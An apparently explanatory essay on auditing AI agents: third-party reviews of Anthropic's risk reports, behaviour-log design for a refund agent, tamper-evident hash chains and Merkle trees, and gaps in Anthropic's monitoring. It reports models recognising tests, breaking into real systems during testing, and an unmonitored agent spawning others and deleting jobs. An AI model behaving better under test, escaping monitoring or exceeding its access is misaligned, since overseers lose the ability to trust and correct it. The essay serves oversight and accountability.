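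The evidence had improved a great deal since the spring, when the main source was a survey. METR still gave little weight to employees' impressions, such as their estimate in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, though it didn't, but in November it could only redact.

### Checking claims or producing evidence

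Cotra argued in September that it was too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a way to check whether the risk of catastrophe is "low" as an auditor can count wrong payments against a limit of one in 10,000.

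Cotra wants companies and assessors to produce much more evidence. An assessor should work like a scientist, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks companies could then learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them on their own systems, which they can't easily do through private channels. She also thinks scientists who don't profit from faster development could help decide the standards, and readers could tell good assessors from careless or overly friendly ones.

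Outsiders would still have to trust that assessors weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept the assessors' judgement on difficult questions. Cotra admits that full openness isn't possible. She offers METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a good example. The report described METR's methods but didn't include METR's code or the instructions it gave its AI tools.

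The May review supports her argument. METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence existed, some of which METR had produced itself. If METR had only checked the report, it could have said that the report's argument was poor but not whether the model was dangerous.

There is also a good case for structured claims and audits. More evidence isn't enough to decide whether a shop should switch on a refund agent or a company should release a model. Someone also has to decide which results would be good enough, preferably before seeing them. An auditor can also check a specific claim against confidential evidence, which would help in cases like the November study, where publishing the evidence was the main difficulty. Even a list of direct questions can be useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made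 METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 weren't misleading.

Structured claims also make criticism more precise. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a full safety case, with eight numbered claims, many smaller ones and a list of limitations. It divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in narrow circumstances. For each part, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

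In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz assessed each claim separately. He accepted that the models probably can't yet carry out complicated plans without revealing them. He disputed that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from widespread undetected misalignment, since its safeguards would have to stop a problem nobody knew about. He also rejected the claim that Anthropic had considered enough dangers. The company lists eight routes to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely, but it built its defences around those eight, so the defences are poor evidence about any route it missed. He still thought "low" was a reasonable rating overall. If the chapter had given only that rating, it would have been much harder to see where he and Anthropic disagreed.

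METR reviewed the same chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say it was based only on the internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, much as it had done with the other section in May.

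A numbered argument can look more rigorous than it is. Multiplying likelihood, harm and unprevented harm is correct in principle, but Anthropic mostly has to describe these factors in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. The August report announced new wording for the thresholds on automated research and on biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz accepts the first change but thinks the second draws attention away from some routes to a weapon. He expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless.

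Cotra considers verification a valuable goal and objects mainly to the timing. Audits of specific claims make sense now for failures that people can define and count, such as double payments. For loss of control, producing evidence should probably come first, but developers should still write down their arguments so that assessors know which evidence to look for.

### Why careful reviewers still disagree

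The shop and the provider can settle on one in 10,000 and 95% confidence because both know what a wrong payment costs. No comparable standard exists for catastrophic risk, so reviewers have to choose their own. In its May review, METR sensibly gave separate verdicts on the information, the reasoning and the conclusion. A single verdict would have hidden that METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had failed to support it.

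Reviewers can also disagree about what a good test result means, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August assessment and says the problem may be more common than it believes. It argues that models recognising tests only partly undermines the results. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, and much more if the model is dangerous.

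Two reviewers can reason correctly from the same test results and still disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose both start by putting the chance at 5%, and the model then passes every test. Both expect a safe model to pass. The first reviewer thinks a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass them 10% of the time, while the second thinks it would do so 80% of the time. The first should now put the chance of danger at about 0.5%, and the second at about 4%, almost eight times as high. More tests of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement if the model could recognise those too. The reviewers would need evidence about whether it could, perhaps from its internal workings or from transcripts of ordinary use.

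The systems also change faster than reviewers can study them. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do, but the model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

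Reviews also take time. METR began its review of the February report in March and published it in May, and the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. The November review covered the models as of mid-July. By contrast, if the provider ran the refund agent's 30,000 tests one at a time, at ten seconds each, it could repeat them all in about three and a half days. The shop can reasonably insist on a full repeat whenever the provider changes the model.

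## What a behaviour log should contain

Some failures get past every test and review, so the designer of a behaviour log has to choose what it records before knowing what will go wrong. Aircraft designers have faced the same problem with flight data recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the first recorders to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry them. Early recorders stored the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the condition of components and the autopilot's settings.

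### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposed that robots carry a similar recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident. Winfield's project built test versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The project then published a draft standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The draft covers only the data and its format.

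Under the draft, one record identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it. A second gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe what the robot did, and can include battery level, sensor readings, sound, camera images, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them. For each motor, the recorder can store the position the robot's controller demanded and the position the motor reached. If a robot's arm hits someone, comparing these positions helps show whether the controller gave a bad command or the motor failed to follow a good one.

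By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands whenever someone gives them. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The images take up most of the space. In the draft's sample records an image is 307,200 bytes, so one every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day. A recorder with 8 gigabytes of storage would hold about three days of records.

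Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The draft suggests that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledges that this would break the one-way rule.

The draft requires each record of the robot's activity to contain only times, the record's length and a checksum, which is a short code for detecting damaged data. Everything else is optional, including the decision and the reason for it, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that is nearly useless to an investigator. Some fields don't apply to every robot, such as a camera field for a robot without a camera, but the draft could have required every robot to record its commands and decisions.

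The draft's sample log mistakenly gives the same time for a command to halt and a later command to run, although the neighbouring records show that about 12 seconds passed between them. An investigator can work this out only because the records are in order, which is a good reason to number log entries as well as timestamp them.

Winfield and colleagues note that the biggest use of such recorders outside aviation is in road vehicles. A car's recorder usually saves data only around a crash, which is enough because a crash is hard to miss and the car normally stops. But an AI agent that issues refunds could pay customers twice for weeks before anyone noticed, and it would keep working and filling its log the whole time.

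### A staged accident

Winfield's project was meant to find out whether such a recorder would help real investigators. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes plans for a mock accident in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed beside her home-help robot. The planning raised an awkward question about what counted as part of the robot, since it might rely on data from other devices in the home.

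*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a different accident, which the project staged in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker, Paul, wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms lift. In the story, Paul argues with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Later Paul is lifting boxes alone when one falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

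Two investigators who had not seen the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log, which contained 12 measurements for every second. The log showed all 12 dropping to zero when Paul fell, which settled a disagreement between two witnesses. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it.

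The log was less help with the argument. It showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But a fault that day had stopped the recorder from receiving data from Paul's muscle sensors, so the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion.

The study calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. That seems too strong, because a broken recorder might also have produced zeros. The investigation team realised this afterwards and recommended adding a heartbeat, a regular entry that means only that the robot is switched on and working.

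The investigators also found the muscle data hard to understand and wanted a tool that could plot it or play it back. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they warned that starting with the log is risky because a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. The study does show that losing a few measurements can leave a simple question unanswered. It can't show how much the recorder improved the investigation, because no second team worked without the log.

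### Fields for an agent's log

A language-model agent has no motors, but the distinction between what a controller demanded and what the motor did still applies. A tool call is what the agent asked for, and the tool's result is what the agent learned had happened. A log needs both, along with enough about the circumstances to explain them. For the refund agent, a useful log would have these fields:

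| Field | What to record | What it could settle about a double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Time and order | When each event started and ended, and its number in the sequence | Whether the second payment followed a delay |
| Versions | The model, its standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools and the surrounding software | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits, how long to wait for a tool | Whether the agent gave up waiting too soon |
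| Inputs | The full text that the model received | Whether the customer asked twice |
| Retrieved documents | The text itself, or its exact version | Which refund policy applied |
| Tool calls | The tool and every value sent to it | How many payments the agent requested |
| Tool results | The full reply, the error, or the lack of a reply | Whether the first payment seemed to have failed |
| Reasoning trace | The text as the software received it | What the model wrote before paying again |
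| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do, and any action the software blocked | Whether there was a cap on refunds |
| Human approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they could see | Whether anyone agreed to the second payment |
| Links | The run or agent that started this run, and any that it started | Whether two runs handled the same refund |

A log needs more than the model's name, because a supplier can release a new model under the same name. The version number of a refund policy is enough only if the shop keeps its old policies. For an approval, the log should include what was on the manager's screen, since a manager who approved a refund without seeing the earlier one didn't knowingly approve a duplicate.

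Links matter more as agents hand work to each other. Suppose the refund agent passes approved claims to a payment agent run by another firm. If the refund agent hands over a claim twice, the customer gets two payments, but each firm's log might look normal, with one payment for each request. If both logs include the claim number, an investigator can match the entries in minutes. Otherwise someone has to match them by time and amount, which is slow and error-prone on a day with several hundred similar refunds.

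The reasoning trace helps to find where an agent went wrong, but it may not accurately explain why. Some suppliers return only a summary of the trace, which the log should label as a summary.

### The log of a double refund

Here is a shortened log for one of the customers who got two refunds on Tuesday:

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11.0 | Run starts | Run 7714; agent release 2.3; language model's January version; instructions version 12 |
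| 2 | 10:02:11.1 | Permissions | Refunds up to $200 without approval; no cap per order |
| 3 | 10:02:11.2 | Input | Customer reports a torn jacket, order 80417 |
| 4 | 10:02:12.6 | Tool call and result | Order 80417: jacket, $38, no earlier refund |
| 5 | 10:02:13.9 | Document retrieved | Refund policy version 31, unchanged since 2 March |
| 6 | 10:02:16.4 | Tool call | Refund $38 on order 80417, refund number A1 |
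| 7 | 10:02:46.4 | Tool result | No reply within 30 seconds |
| 8 | 10:02:48.0 | Reasoning trace | The refund failed, so I should try again |
| 9 | 10:02:48.3 | Tool call | Refund $38 on order 80417, refund number A2 |
| 10 | 10:02:49.5 | Tool result | A2 accepted |
| 11 | 10:02:51.0 | Final answer | Refund issued |
| 12 | 10:03:20.2 | Late result | A1 accepted |

The tool result in entry 7 shows that the cause was a missing answer from the payment system to the first refund request, which the agent treated as a failure. The refund numbers in entries 6 and 9 differ, so the payment system didn't reject the second request as a repeat.

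Other fields in the log rule out the remaining explanations. Both payments came from run 7714, so the customer had not set off two runs by writing twice. The policy had not changed since March, so an edit on Monday night was not the cause. The agent sent two requests, so the payment company had not duplicated a single request.

Entry 12 arrived half a minute after the agent finished. Software that stops logging at the final answer would miss it, and the log would contain one failed payment and one successful one. The shop would have to ask the payment company what happened to A1.

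This log shows what happened to one customer. To find out whether other customers had the same problem, the shop would search for runs in which a payment got no reply and the agent then sent another for the same order. Software can easily do this if "no reply" is always recorded as the same code in the same field. If the wording varies from tool to tool, someone may have to read several hundred logs.

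A fault in the payment tool could produce the same bank statement. Many programs automatically resend a network request that gets no answer. If the payment tool did this, the transcript would show one tool call and one result, with no sign of an error. Only a record of the network requests would show that the tool had sent two. The provider would then need to change the payment tool, because rewriting the agent's instructions would not help.

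### Reconstructing a run and replaying it

Investigators can reconstruct a run by working out from the log what happened. They can also replay it by running the agent again from the same starting point, to see whether it makes the same mistake and whether a change would prevent it. Replay can show things that the log can't, such as how often the agent would pay twice in this situation, but it often fails to reproduce the original run.

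Random sampling is one reason a replay may differ from the original run. A language model usually chooses each token at random from a range of likely ones. Suppose that at every point a replay has a 99% chance of choosing the same token as the original run. Over 500 tokens, the chance of an exact match is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The agent can repeat its mistake in different words, but whether it does so may also depend on chance. If the agent pays again in a tenth of the cases where the payment system stalls, a single replay will probably not show a double payment, even if it reproduces the stall perfectly. The investigator would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

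Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, removes most of this randomness. But if the original agent ran at a higher temperature, this also changes the agent under investigation. Small rounding differences between computers can still occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model takes.

The model may also have changed. The provider licenses its language model from a supplier, so it can't keep a copy of the January version, and the supplier may withdraw that version before anyone investigates. A replay on the newer model would show how that model behaves, which would help in deciding whether to keep using the agent but wouldn't explain what happened on Tuesday.

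The outside world will have changed too. If the agent looks up order 80417 again, it will find two refunds and probably won't issue another. If it does, the replay could pay the customer a third time. Investigators therefore disconnect the agent from live systems and feed it the results recorded in the log. This works only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If it checks the shop's account before paying again, the log will have no result for that call, because the original agent didn't make it.

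A partial replay avoids much of this trouble. The investigator gives the model exactly the text it had received by the end of entry 7, lets it write the next step, and repeats this 1,000 times without sending any payments. Suppose the next step is a request for a second payment in 100 of the runs. The investigator can then rerun the test after adding an instruction to check the account first. If the number of second requests falls to two, the instruction helps a lot, but the payment system should still reject repeat payments. A partial replay requires the same model version, settings and tools, and every word of the text the model received. A log that holds only a summary of that text may be enough for reconstruction but not for replay.

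### Standards for AI logs

Companies currently choose their own fields and formats. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, for a vote that ended in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard was still at the final-draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its plan for a national version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the European edition is due to be published in June 2027.

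In the 2025 draft, a log entry can include the time, the source, the type of event, the data itself and a rating of how serious the event is. Three kinds of events trigger an entry. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a user's request, an unusual input or a software error. Others come from automatic monitoring, for example when the system starts to receive inputs it wasn't designed for. The rest come from people overseeing the system.

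Under the draft, each organisation must decide from its risk assessment which events to detect and which to log, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers everything from medical scanners to chatbots, but it means a log can miss the same problems as the tests. The refund agent's provider never considered a slow payment system, so it might not have thought to log how long each payment took. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Logging every tool call with its result is a good precaution because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the failure.

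The documentation also has to cover what the system does when logging fails, for instance because the storage is full. The right response depends on the system. A refund agent should probably stop making payments, since a customer can wait a day for a $38 refund. Software that monitors a patient's heartbeat should keep running and alert someone.

A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, would connect the ISO/IEC draft to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it refers to the ISO/IEC text. It also covers how to identify events worth logging, which events the deployer should monitor, and what the instructions for use should contain. Smith reported in June that the European standard was at an earlier stage than the ISO/IEC draft.

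Software engineers have meanwhile been agreeing on names for the data. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies already use to monitor their software. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and labelled details. Each span can point to the one that caused it, so a tool can display a run as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for agents, with labels that include the agent's name and identifier.

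Both sets of conventions carry the status "Development", so the names may still change. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, considers the labels for ordinary chat mature enough for everyday use but says those for agents and for groups of agents working together are still evolving.

These conventions work well for recording the automatic repeat described above. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that OpenTelemetry already had spans for network requests and database queries. If the provider records these as well as the agent's own spans, both payment requests will appear under the single tool call that produced them.

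The default settings are a problem for investigators, though. Greptime and OpenObserve both explain that the software records the text of prompts and responses only if someone turns this on. By default, a company might get the model's name, the time each call took and the number of tokens, but not what the customer or the model wrote. This default is reasonable because the text is often personal. But a company can easily believe it is keeping full logs and learn only after an incident that the text is missing.

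### How much to keep

Text logs take up little space. Suppose the provider's agent works for several hundred shops and handles 100,000 runs a day, with 200 kilobytes of log for each. That is 20 gigabytes a day, or 3.6 terabytes over 180 days. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it all would cost $72 a month. Making the logs quick to search would cost more, but most companies that handle payments should be able to afford the total. A single shop with 300 refunds a day would need 10.8 gigabytes for the same period.

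Storing the model's full input at every step can make these figures much larger, because an agent usually sends the model the whole history of the run each time. If each step adds 4 kilobytes, a run of ten steps contains 40 kilobytes of text, but the log takes up 220 kilobytes. For a run of 100 steps, the figures are 400 kilobytes and about 20 megabytes. It is better to store each piece of text once and record which pieces the model received at each step. Agents on long tasks sometimes replace their history with a summary to save space. The log then has to include the summary, because that is what the model received.

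Images take up far more space. An agent that uses a web browser might take 50 screenshots in a run, at 500 kilobytes each. At 100,000 runs a day, the screenshots would fill 2.5 terabytes a day, or 450 terabytes over 180 days. Storing those 450 terabytes at the same price would cost $9,000 a month.

A company that can't keep everything could log a random sample. If the agent does 100,000 runs a day, a 1% sample gives 1,000 a day, which is plenty for estimating how often the agent refuses a claim or how long it takes. Sampling is much worse for studying rare failures. If the agent pays twice in one run out of 10,000, there will be ten double payments a day, and the sample will include one about every ten days. Sampling is also no use to most customers who complain about a particular refund, because there is a 99% chance that the company kept no record of it.

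The company could instead keep a log only when something triggers it, as a car's recorder does. This captures rare events without keeping every log, but only if someone has foreseen them. A trigger for refused payments would have missed the double refunds, because the payment system refused nothing. The software also has to store each complete run temporarily, because the events that explain a problem usually happen before the trigger. The first clear sign of the double refunds might be a bank statement that arrives a week later, and software that holds each run for an hour would have deleted the evidence by then.

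A log that overwrites its oldest entries, like the robot's, can lose the record of how a fault began because of the fault itself. If a faulty agent gets stuck in a loop and writes ten times as much as usual, storage that normally holds 180 days of entries will eventually hold only 18.

Companies can combine these methods. The provider could keep a short record of every run for the full 180 days, with the times, versions, tool calls and results but none of the longer text. At 2 kilobytes each, these records would take up 36 gigabytes, a hundredth of the full log. The provider could also keep the full text of every run for 30 days, which would need another 600 gigabytes. It could keep that text longer after a complaint, a delayed payment or a human override, and for a random sample of ordinary runs.

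The short records would have been enough to explain the double refunds, because the cause was in a tool result and two refund numbers. They would help much less with a customer's claim that the agent misunderstood a complaint, since an investigator would need to read what the customer wrote. If that customer waits six weeks to object, the full text will probably be gone.

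## How to tell whether a log is complete and unaltered

The provider of the refund agent keeps the log that would show whether the provider was to blame for the double refunds. The shop therefore has reason to worry about the log's integrity, since someone may have changed entries after the software wrote them, and its completeness, since some events may never have been logged. Cryptography works well against altered entries but does little to reveal missing ones. At Anthropic, events went missing from a log for eleven months.

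### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same code, and even a small change to the input gives a very different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, so two different log entries will practically never share one by accident. Nobody has published a way to create two entries with the same SHA-256 code on purpose. Researchers did this in 2017 for SHA-1, an older function, so a log meant to last for years should record which function it uses.

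The shop could keep a hash of the whole log file and compare it later, but the file changes every time the agent does something. A hash chain is better suited to a growing log. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before. Here are four entries from the double refund, with invented codes of four characters:

| No. | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash | Own hash after someone edits entry 2 and covers it up |
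|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund A1 requested | none | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | No reply within 30 seconds | 7c1e | 40b9 | d25f |
| 3 | Refund A2 requested | 40b9 | e683 | 8a07 |
| 4 | A2 accepted | e683 | 19da | 5be4 |

Suppose someone at the provider wants to blame the payment company and changes entry 2 to "A1 refused". The agent's second request would then look reasonable. But anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets d25f, while the log still has 40b9. The culprit can replace 40b9 with d25f, but then entry 3 contains the wrong hash for entry 2. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash, so entry 4 then contains the wrong hash for entry 3. Once the culprit has corrected entry 4 as well, the chain has no errors left, and a computer can make all these changes in well under a second.

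The only evidence left is the last hash, which has changed from 19da to 5be4. If the provider had already sent 19da to the shop, the shop could see that someone had changed the log. If nobody outside the provider has a copy of an earlier hash, the chain does not protect against the provider, which could even have invented the entire log after the fact.

How often the provider hands over the latest hash also matters. If it does so only at midnight, it has almost 14 hours to rewrite the entry for a payment made at 10:02 in the morning. Sending a hash every minute would cut that to a minute at most, and the hashes would add up to only 46 kilobytes a day. The shop could also use the first hash that fails to match to identify the minute in which the altered entry was originally written. It would still need a backup to find out what the entry originally contained.

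The provider will eventually have to delete old entries, which would break a chain built this way. To prevent this, it can hash each entry's text and build the chain from those hashes, then delete the text when necessary and keep the hash. But short entries such as "Refund $38 on order 80417" are easy to guess, and anyone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the two. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text.

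### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

Checking one entry in a simple chain is awkward. A customer who wanted to confirm that the log still contained the record of their refund would need every entry the provider had logged since, including other customers' messages.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For a log of four entries it works like this:

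1. The software hashes the entries to get H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 and H34 together to get the root.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the provider gives the customer two hashes, H1 and H34, which are called an inclusion proof. The customer hashes entry 2, combines the result with H1 to get H12, and then combines H12 with H34. If the result matches the root that the customer already has from a trusted source, entry 2 is in the log, unaltered. The customer doesn't see anyone else's entries in the process.

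Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. If a single tree held all of them, a proof for any one would need at most 29 hashes, because 481 million is between 2^28 (about 268 million) and 2^29 (about 537 million). At 32 bytes each, 29 hashes take up 928 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text.

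Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind through a system called Certificate Transparency. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real website. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and obtained a false one for Google. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, whose public logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the root. The public log behind signed model files works much the same way.

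The operator also has to provide a consistency proof, which shows that it has only added entries, without changing or removing old ones. Suppose the log of four entries grows to six. The operator publishes the new root and supplies H56, the combined hash of the two new entries. Anyone who has the old root can hash it together with H56. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

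A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to a different audience. Both would pass every check described so far. To catch this, the audiences have to compare the roots they received or rely on an outside witness. A witness stores the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof for each new root, and signs the new root if the proof is valid. People then accept only roots the witness has signed.

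An auditor or the payment company could act as the witness for the refund agent's log. A witness handles only hashes, so it doesn't need to see customers' messages. It should be someone who would be worse off if they helped the provider lie, so the payment company is a good choice if the provider might want to blame it for the double refunds.

### What an unaltered log can leave out

If someone outside the provider holds the latest hash, these methods prove that nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the entries it covers. They don't prove that the entries were true or that the software made an entry for every event. For example, a bug might make the software write "no reply" when the payment system had refused the request, and the chain would preserve that mistake.

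Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among their checks for the EU AI Act, under human oversight. The assessor has to ensure that these logs record the system's actions and decisions. Recomputing the hashes tests only whether a log has been altered. To check that the log includes all of the system's actions and decisions, the assessor needs another way of knowing what the system did.

Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a new public certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it in their logs. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use to an attacker. The shop could ask for a similar check. If the payment system accepted a refund request only with a signed receipt from the log, the agent could hardly make an unlogged payment. This works for actions that have to go through a single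 system, but much less well for things like a misleading answer to a customer.

Completeness can also fail when someone chooses which records to examine. After Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs it had reviewed covered, and whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Hashes could have shown that those 141,006 records were unaltered, but not what they covered or whether there were other incidents. Anthropic did find a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

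### The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs meant to detect and block attempts to get help with biological weapons. It released the first models protected this way in May 2025, but until April 2026 no blocking classifier checked conversations on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

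The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the people who review flagged conversations. A hash chain would have passed every check for the whole eleven months, because the missing entries were never written, rather than altered or deleted.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports how Anthropic found the gap. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026, but it was about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

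The transcripts had survived, because the setting didn't affect them. Anthropic could therefore have Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | not reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
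| Everyone else | 62 | all 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations might have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks and most of the conversations were short.

That seems a reasonable conclusion, but the search was a poor substitute for the missing record. It came months too late to block any answer that the classifiers should have stopped. It used a different model from the original classifiers, so it may have flagged different conversations. It may also have missed anyone who spread their questions over many short conversations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic makes a similar point in arguing for keeping customers' data for 30 days, saying that the steps towards a biological weapon may look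 harmless when each request is viewed alone.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It says such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

The gap also undermined Anthropic's February risk report, which had rated the relevant risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low" while the classifiers were off and had not considered the contractor platforms. The company now says that the rating should have been "low", and that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

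### How to look for missing entries

Anthropic lost the flags because one setting controlled both a safeguard and its record. It could recover some information because a different system kept the transcripts. A company can create this kind of separation deliberately by giving another team control of the log store. The people who run the refund agent could then add entries but not change or delete them, or turn logging off. Any change to the logging settings should create its own entry and alert someone outside the team that made it. Logs must also be protected from the agents whose behaviour they record.

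Some gaps are visible in the log itself. If numbered entries go from 5,011 to 5,013, one is missing. If a run has a first entry but no last one, the software may have crashed or lost its connection to the log. A heartbeat, the regular entry that the exoskeleton investigators recommended, shows that the recorder was still working during a quiet period. None of these checks can detect an event that the software was never set up to record, since it would leave no gap in the numbering.

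For those events, someone has to know roughly how many entries to expect. The later search flagged 440 transcripts from the contractor platforms, not counting Anthropic's own teams, an average of more than one a day. Most came from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the original classifiers should have flagged some. They might have flagged a different number, and red-teaming probably came in bursts, but several months without a flag should have looked odd to anyone who was counting. An automatic alert for a month with no flags would have taken little work to set up. A company can also send a harmless test message through every platform each day, written so that it is certain to be flagged, and check that the flag arrives.

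The best evidence of a missing entry is usually a record that another organisation keeps for its own reasons, such as the shop's bank statement. Suppose the log has 300 accepted refunds for a day and the statement has 304. If the shop matches them by refund number, it might find six payments with no log entry and two log entries with no payment. The log would then have eight errors, but comparing only the totals would suggest four.

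Another check is to compare the log with the bill from the company that supplies the language model. If the provider logged 600,000 calls to the model on a day when the supplier charged for 630,000, then 30,000 calls are missing from the log. The cause might be innocent, such as software that repeats failed requests without logging each attempt. Records of network traffic can help to identify the cause, because they show which machine made the calls and when, even if they don't include the text.

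Outside records help only with events that leave a trace elsewhere. A refund that the agent wrongly refuses doesn't appear on any bank statement. If the log has no entry for it either, the shop will probably hear about it only if the customer complains.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also found some unlogged agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An employee whose AI use was not logged had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, that agent started others that also ran outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented part of what happened, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such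 computers.

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's plan to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities" by the time its models reach its threshold for automated research. He thinks the company is not close to completing the set of measures that includes this plan. Central logs would make it easier to notice when a team or platform sends no records. But one wrong setting could also keep many more records out of the logs at once, so Anthropic would still need bills, network records and other evidence from outside the central store.

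## Finding failures in the logs and learning from them

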